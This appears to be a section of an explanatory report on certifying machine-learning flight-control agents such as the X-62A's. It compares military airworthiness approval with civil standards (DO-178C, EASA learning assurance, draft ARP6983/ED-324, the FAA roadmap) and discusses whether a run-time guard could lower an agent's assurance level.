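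However, the separation ends at the commander of Air Force Materiel Command, who is the airworthiness authority and whose command includes both the Test Center, which flies the X-62A, and the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed some of its agents. For experiments, the 2024 memo reduced the separation further by putting assessment, risk acceptance and approval in one operational chain, such as the laboratory's or the Test Center's. The Air Force expected its wider reforms to cut the laboratory's workload by 50–75%, and planned to make the changes permanent in a new instruction, which it published in June 2025. It isn't clear whether the reforms affected Kendall's flight, which took place less than a month after the memo.

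Faster approval isn't necessarily less safe. Asking several officials to accept the same known risk can add months without revealing anything new, and local engineers may understand the X-62A better than a distant office does. The approvers also have a reason to be careful, because their colleagues fly in the aircraft. A separate civil regulator doesn't guarantee safety either. The FAA delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people.

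The Air Force's internal separation therefore seems adequate for a small test over a closed range with briefed crews. It is less convincing for a fleet of drones that the service wants quickly, especially if they will fly near people who haven't agreed to the risk. Engineers from another service could review the collision hazard without a new regulator, and the Air Force already accepts other services' airworthiness approvals where appropriate. The Air Force could also publish how often its reviewers restrict or refuse AI flights, which would show whether their independence makes a difference.

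The 2025 policy also has an exception that lets military commanders fly a mission with prudent precautions when a timely assessment or approval isn't feasible. A test planned months in advance could hardly qualify, but in a war, a commander might use the exception to fly a drone with an unassessed agent beside a crewed fighter.

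## Civil certification standards for machine learning

Airline passengers haven't volunteered to test flight software, so civil regulators judge a design before it enters service, starting with the harm a failure could do. The worse the harm, the rarer the failure must be, and the more rigorously engineers must develop any component that could cause it. The table shows the scale for large airliners. The last column gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software.

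| Worst effect of a failure | Must be rarer than, per flight hour | Assurance level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
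| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left one accident in 10 million hours for all systems. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The limits are more lenient for small aircraft. For a catastrophic failure on the lightest single-engine aeroplanes, FAA guidance has accepted a probability of one in a million per flight hour and assurance level C.

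Nobody can test software for billions of hours, so the assurance level substitutes for a measured failure rate. It sets how many objectives developers must meet, from writing requirements to reviewing code, on the theory that careful work leaves few errors. Nobody can prove that a program meeting all 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours, but programs developed this way have an excellent record.

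### Why neural networks strain DO-178C

In ordinary flight software, a requirement such as "never command more than 7 g" leads to particular lines of code, perhaps one that replaces any larger command with 7. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line, or the line back to the requirement. A line with no requirement behind it may make the program do something nobody asked for.

In a neural network, thousands of parameters together produce whatever g limit the network has, and no single parameter holds the 7 g limit. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written requirements, and that people can't interpret the parameters well enough to link that behaviour to the requirements.

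DO-178C also requires structural coverage at levels A to C. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, then check that those tests have run every statement in the program. At level B the tests must also produce both outcomes of every decision in the code, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. Measuring coverage exposes code that the tests never reached. But a neural network runs the same few lines of arithmetic for every input, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

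The tiny network from the earlier proof shows why this is a problem. It turns a measurement d, between 0 and 2, into a command in g. Suppose a second training run produces slightly different parameters:

first network: g = 4 + 2h₁ − 3h₂
second network: g = 4 + 4h₁ − 7h₂

As before, h₁ is max(0, d) and h₂ is max(0, d − 1). At d = 2 both networks command 5 g, and this one test runs every line of code. Adding a test at d = 0, where both command 4 g, covers each neuron's on and off states, which would satisfy the coverage rule even at level A. Both networks pass these two tests with complete coverage, but at d = 1 the first commands 6 g and the second commands 8 g, exceeding the 7 g limit.

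A careful tester would try d = 1 anyway in a network this small. But a network with a dozen inputs and thousands of neurons has far too many such points to try, and the coverage figure no longer helps identify the ones the tester has missed.

### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance, which means planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model that justify confidence in the model's behaviour. Engineers can't trace each command to a requirement, so they try to show that the network was trained on the right data, works on cases outside that data, and stays within conditions they have defined.

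Certification starts with defining the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as central to EASA's approach. For a dogfighting agent, the domain might include heights from 10,000 to 22,000 feet, one opponent, and position data less than a tenth of a second old. EASA regards the domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the agency's latest concept paper. It is a weaker check than traceability because an agent can turn the wrong way in conditions that are within its domain.

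The data then have to cover the domain. Suppose the agent uses six measurements and engineers divide each into ten ranges, which gives a million combinations. Ten million examples would average ten per combination, but real examples cluster around common situations, so a rare one, such as a late, steep crossing, might have none. Engineers also have to check that the examples are correct, record where they came from, and keep some out of training for the final tests.

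Developers record the data, settings and software used to train each version of the model, so that an investigator can later trace an error to its source. If they want to use the training process as evidence that the model is safe, EASA expects them to qualify the training tools too, but it prefers that they rely on evidence about the finished model.

Generalisation means performing well on cases outside the training data. EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network might do on new cases than in its tests. One standard bound, for n independent test cases, is

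true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance that the tests are misleading. With 10,000 cases, a measured error rate of 1% and δ set at 5%, the true rate is at most about 2.2%. Reducing the added margin to one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion cases. A network that made no errors at all would need only about 300,000 to support a rate of one in 100,000, by the same calculation as for clean flight hours. Both results hold only if the test cases come from the same mix of situations the network will meet in service.

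These are error rates per input, but the safety targets are per flight hour. An agent that sends 50 commands a second sends 180,000 an hour. If every wrong command caused a major failure, level C's target would allow only one wrong command in 18 billion. That is too strict, since a wrong command lasting a fiftieth of a second rarely matters. But wrong commands tend to occur in succession, because the agent sees nearly the same situation at each step. An applicant should therefore count longer errors, such as a turn in the wrong direction lasting half a second, and would have to agree on that definition with the regulator first.

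Robustness concerns how much small disturbances affect the command. The first network's command changes by at most 2 g for each unit of d, so a sensor error of 0.05 changes it by no more than 0.1 g. In the second network, the same error could change the command by 0.2 g. To establish such a limit for a large network, engineers would need the proof methods used on ACAS Xu. Otherwise, they would have to settle for testing many small disturbances.

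Finally, engineers move the frozen model to the aircraft's computer, which usually has less memory and processing power than the machines used for training. Suppose they save memory by storing each parameter as one of 256 values between −4 and 4. Each parameter is then off by up to 0.016. In a neuron that adds up 300 inputs of size 1, the errors would typically add up to about 0.16, but could reach 4.7 if they all had the same sign. EASA therefore wants evidence that the conversion hasn't made the model worse. Any later change to the computer or the development tools requires a new analysis of its effects.

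Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about a standard built mainly around the development process. It would rather evaluate the model that flies, including its precision, expected error, sensitivity to disturbances, and behaviour inside and outside its domain. The FAA's approach seems better for an agent that changes often, because a good process can still produce a bad version. But testing the finished model can't replace checks on the data. If the training data contain no steep crossings, test data from the same source probably won't either, so the agent can pass without being tested on them.

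### The draft industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE numbers the committee's main document ARP6983, and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. The committee hopes that American and European regulators will both accept the document, as they accepted DO-178C.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a draft of the standard's first issue, which the committee presented to the FAA. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that engineers train by supervised learning (from examples with known right answers) and then freeze. Engineers still have to assess the hazards of the whole function first, and they can't use the standard if that assessment gives a level higher than C. The committee has left reinforcement learning to the second issue.

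According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, committee members hadn't agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026.

It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is targeted for 30 June 2027. The committee will presumably want that report before it finishes the second issue, so an agreed standard for agents like the X-62A's is probably years away.

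### EASA's proposal and concept papers

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to decisions. At level 1, the AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At level 2, it can act automatically under the oversight of a person who can override it. At level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so a level 1 system could still have a high assurance level if bad advice could cause an accident.

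EASA publishes concept papers to show applicants what it is likely to expect. The 2024 edition covered AI levels 1 and 2, and EASA warned that its objectives were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, with no machine-learning components at assurance levels A or B.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and AI level 3, including operations with no person present. Comments were due by 12 August. The announcement doesn't mention models that keep learning in service. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether the proposal covers them, because developers can freeze a reinforcement learning agent before it flies.

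Concept papers have no legal force, and EASA took its first step towards rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires the agency to bring its aviation rules into line. The proposal prepares for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), so it doesn't extend to AI level 3.

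Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation. An applicant with a flight-control agent therefore has a fair idea of EASA's thinking but no final rule to meet.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA has taken a more gradual approach, set out in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It keeps existing safety rules and assurance levels and adds new methods only where the old ones are inadequate. The FAA holds the designer responsible for the AI's behaviour and rejects descriptions of AI as a "copilot" because they make that responsibility less clear.

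The FAA plans different assurance methods for "learned" (frozen) AI and "learning" AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the agency's first approvals will be for models that do not change after deployment.

The roadmap includes a precedent relevant to flight agents, the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems. Their developers used what the FAA describes as machine learning to produce weighted models of risk, replacing an older system that engineers had designed scenario by scenario. The optimisation behind ACAS X is closely related to reinforcement learning, but it produces a fixed table of advice that engineers can inspect and test entry by entry. A regulator may therefore have less trouble with using a computer to find the best action than with storing the answer in a neural network.

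The FAA hasn't yet followed the roadmap with detailed certification rules for machine learning. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on machine learning or any other subject. Applicants still have to settle new questions with the FAA one project at a time.

### A cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, has been through this process with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. It has assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so bad advice would have little effect on safety.

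Collins sent the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. They then agreed on what evidence would show that such a network meets the rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document used to settle a certification question that existing guidance doesn't cover.

Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project shows that neural networks can be certified under existing processes. Cofer, one of the three authors, works for Collins. The claim goes a little further than the evidence, because an agreed means of compliance defines what an applicant must prove, and the applicant still has to prove it for the finished product.

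The case is also about as easy as one could choose. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, so it doesn't matter that one test can reach every neuron. If the original algorithm gives the right altitude, engineers can use it to produce as many correct examples as they like and compare the network's outputs with them. They have no such algorithm for checking a dogfighting agent. The Collins agreement is good evidence that the FAA will work with applicants on neural networks, but it provides little evidence about networks that move the controls.

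### An X-62A-style agent as an applicant

Suppose a developer wanted civil certification for an agent like the X-62A's, flying within 1,000 feet of crewed aircraft. Military aircraft don't need this certification, but the example shows how far current civil methods are from covering such an agent. A wrong turn could kill everyone in both aircraft, so the agent would need level A unless other protections were credited.

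| Feature of the agent | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in flight | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted as "learned" AI |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Left to the second issue | Outside the first approvals; included in the 2026 concept paper | Case by case |
| Needs level A | Excluded | Excluded at first | Less critical uses come first |
| Retrained after approval | Changed software, needing new evidence | New version, needing its own records and checks | Outside the first approvals |

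The agent meets only the requirement that it be frozen, meaning that it does not learn in flight. An agent that learned in flight would fail this requirement too, because the draft standard excludes such agents and the regulators' first approvals don't cover them.

Using an agent trained by reinforcement learning to produce training data for a second network does not remove the obstacle to certification. A developer could record the agent's commands in millions of simulated fights and use them as the "right answers" for the second network, which would then be a product of supervised learning. But EASA also requires correct data, and nobody can show that the first agent's commands were correct.

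Criticality is a harder problem. With a person on board, the agent would probably be AI level 2, within the scope of EASA's proposal, while an uncrewed version would be level 3. But the assurance level depends on what a failure could do, and a safety pilot who can't take over in time doesn't make a wrong turn less dangerous. EASA (2026) similarly warns in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

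Changing the agent after approval may be the biggest practical obstacle. If assuring one version takes three months and the developer retrains every week, a dozen newer versions will exist by the time the first is approved. The developer could release only two versions a year, which is normal for avionics but would lose much of the benefit of quick retraining. Or the regulator could approve a range of changes in advance, as American medical regulators do for some AI devices. That would require a limit on how badly any version in the range could behave, and a guard is the most obvious way to set one.

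### Should a guard lower the AI's assurance level?

ARP4754B, the industry standard for developing aircraft systems, already gives conventional systems credit for independent protection. If two independent components would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, engineers may develop one at level A and the other as low as level C, or both at level B. With a level A guard, an AI agent might need only level C, the highest level that the draft machine-learning standard covers. This would solve the criticality problem, but the exclusion of reinforcement learning would remain.

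Supporters of credit can also point to EASA's treatment of AI tools that aviation organisations use on the ground. In its conference paper, EASA accepts that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A guard similarly checks each command in flight before the aircraft carries it out. The comparison is imperfect because the guard checks only whether a command would break certain limits, though those limits are supposed to be the ones that matter for safety.

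Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA allows no reduction in assurance level "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system", and the FAA gave Collins no reduction on those grounds either. These refusals don't rule out credit for a guard, which provides a specific protection that engineers can test, whereas a network inside a larger computer gets no protection from the rest of that computer. The ASTM guidance on run time assurance likewise leaves the AI's assurance level to be settled during certification.

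*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two related ideas in EASA's latest concept paper. The first is a "net safety benefit", which could lower an AI's assurance level by one if the AI makes flying safer overall. It wouldn't help here, because EASA excludes the most catastrophic failures. The second is an independent system that oversees an AI in place of a person. This is much closer to a guard, but EASA presents it as a way to meet the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. The essay doesn't connect it with a lower assurance level.

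The best argument against generous credit is the target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To meet it, the agent's rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the guard's chance of missing one must stay below that rate. The table assumes that the guard is equally likely to miss every kind of error. Its last column gives the number of successful interventions in a row needed to support the guard's chance of a miss at 95% confidence.

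| Agent's dangerous errors | Guard may miss at most | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A poor agent would need an almost perfect guard. If the agent meets level C's numerical target, engineers could realistically show that the guard is reliable enough in simulation, with flight tests to check the simulator. This supports a reduction to level C, but not accepting an agent of any quality. Completing the level C objectives wouldn't prove that the agent meets the target, so the developer would also have to measure how often the agent needs the guard.

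The guard must also be independent of the agent. ARP4754B gives no credit for two components when one fault can defeat both, so a guard that relied on the agent's position data wouldn't qualify. Proof can replace some of the 30,000 tests, but only for the guard's calculations, because it can't show that the data are right.

The most useful new evidence would come from trying to make the guard fail. Engineers could train a second agent by reinforcement learning and reward it only for causing a collision despite the guard. If the agent kept failing after hundreds of millions of simulated fights, regulators would have good reason to expect the guard to cope with ordinary agents, including versions retrained after approval. If it succeeded, engineers would learn how the guard fails. The result would depend on the simulator, so engineers would need to repeat the most dangerous attacks in a real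 aircraft against a simulated opponent.

In service, the operator could count the guard's interventions and suspend any version of the agent that exceeded an agreed rate. If the agent is supposed to make no more than one dangerous error per 100,000 hours, two interventions in the first 1,000 hours would be a strong sign that something was wrong with it. The rate would have to exclude needless interventions, though.

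It already seems reasonable to give a guard certification credit for enforcing limits such as minimum height and geofences, which it can check using only the aircraft's own state and a map. Auto GCAS and Guardrails have enforced such limits in flight, but there is no comparable evidence yet that a guard can keep a dogfighting agent away from a real jet.

Partial credit wouldn't lower the assurance level of an agent that flies close to other aircraft, because its worst remaining hazard sets that level. An AI-flown cargo drone in its own airspace could benefit from partial credit much sooner than a drone flying 500 feet from a fighter.
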